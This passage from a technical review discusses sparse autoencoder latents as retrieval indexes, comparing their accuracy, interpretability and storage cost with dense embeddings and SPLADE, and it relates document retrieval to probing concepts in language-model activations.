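
The contrastive code lost about one point in classification but five to seven in search. It beat the shortened dense embedding on three of the four datasets, though the comparison is uneven because Stella is a different model and Wen and colleagues trained their codes on other parts of the same datasets. They report a 61-fold speedup over the original embeddings in their text but 37.6-fold in their table. Both figures come from comparing each query with every entry on a graphics processor. Large search engines often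 use approximate methods that skip most entries, so they could gain much less.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, put latents into an inverted index in place of words and scored them with a formula like BM25's. On MS MARCO, the original dense model scored 0.411. An index with about 65 latents per passage scored 0.368, and one with about 23 scored 0.343, compared with 0.340 for a SPLADE model whose index was more than four times as large. Ranking by dot products of the dense vectors rebuilt by the larger index's autoencoder scored 0.371, so almost all of that index's loss came from what the autoencoder failed to preserve rather than from using an index.

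The latents also made the results easier to explain. In one example, a query about the "womb" and a passage about the "uterus" shared a latent described as "Uterine anatomy and health significance". People who saw only the descriptions and strengths of a passage's latents could pick it out of ten passages 94 per cent of the time. The other nine were random, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. In a harder test, people correctly predicted which of two correct passages the dense model would rank higher 90 per cent of the time. But more accurate autoencoders had latents that were harder to interpret. When GPT-4.1 mini had to find the one passage in ten that didn't activate a latent, it succeeded 86 per cent of the time for the sparsest autoencoder and 76 per cent for the most accurate one.

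Clavié and colleagues object that Park and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection. Clavié's group trained its own autoencoders on general web text and applied them to each token's vector before the model combined the vectors into one embedding. This raised Contriever's average score over 15 datasets from 0.415 to 0.474 and that of Nomic, a stronger dense model, from 0.521 to 0.526, but lowered the multi-vector system's from 0.547 to 0.500. On LIMIT, Contriever's share of correct documents in the top 100 rose from 5 to 73 per cent. The sparse index used the separate token vectors, so this gain doesn't show that Contriever's single embedding already contained the information.

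### How much storage a sparse code saves

A million dense embeddings of 1,024 numbers, at four bytes each, take up

1,000,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.1 GB

With 32 active latents per text, each needing four bytes for the latent's number and four for its strength, the sparse codes take up

1,000,000 × 32 × 8 bytes ≈ 0.26 GB

The sparse codes are 16 times smaller than uncompressed dense vectors, but dense vectors can be compressed. Storing each dense number in one byte reduces the total to about 1 GB, and keeping only 256 of those numbers per vector reduces it to 0.26 GB, the same as the sparse codes. Keeping all the numbers at one bit each would take only 0.13 GB. Sparse codes can also be made smaller, as in Park and colleagues' smaller index, which takes up 0.57 GB for 8.8 million passages, or less than three bytes per active latent.

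The sum also leaves out the documents, the models that compute the vectors, and any extra structure that speeds up the search. Most importantly, it omits search accuracy. A fair comparison would fix the accuracy and measure the total storage and time each method needs to reach it.

### From documents back to concepts

Retrieving documents is mathematically similar to reading concepts from a language model's activations. The query corresponds to the activation vector, each document embedding to a linear probe, and the relevant documents to the active concepts. The limits proved for search therefore also apply to which sets of concepts a fixed collection of probes can detect.

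However, search can need far fewer dimensions than the bound by Garg and colleagues requires for linear reading. This is because a search engine can place each query vector wherever it works best, while their bound assumes that the activation vector is a sum of fixed directions. Search also only has to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones, without measuring strengths. A network that adjusted its vectors to each combination of concepts might make more concepts readable by probes, but the results on search don't show that language models do this.

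The failures on LIMIT don't show that language models lack the relevant concepts. A language model keeps a vector for each token and can compare them over many layers, while a dense search engine scores each document with one dot product. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly.

Good search results are also only weak evidence that latents are a model's real units, because an index works if related texts activate the same latents, even if each latent mixes several concepts. In Clavié and colleagues' dictionary, about a third of the latents tracked particular words, most of the rest tracked broad topics, and only about 10 per cent stood for a narrow concept such as buying. Learned latents do seem better than arbitrary ones. *From Tokens to Concepts* (Zong, Vast and colleagues, 2026) matched SPLADE's accuracy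 after replacing its vocabulary with latents, but got worse results when it started from random directions.

Embeddings of whole texts may also be easier to divide into readable parts than a language model's activations. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher interpretability scores for latents learned from embeddings.
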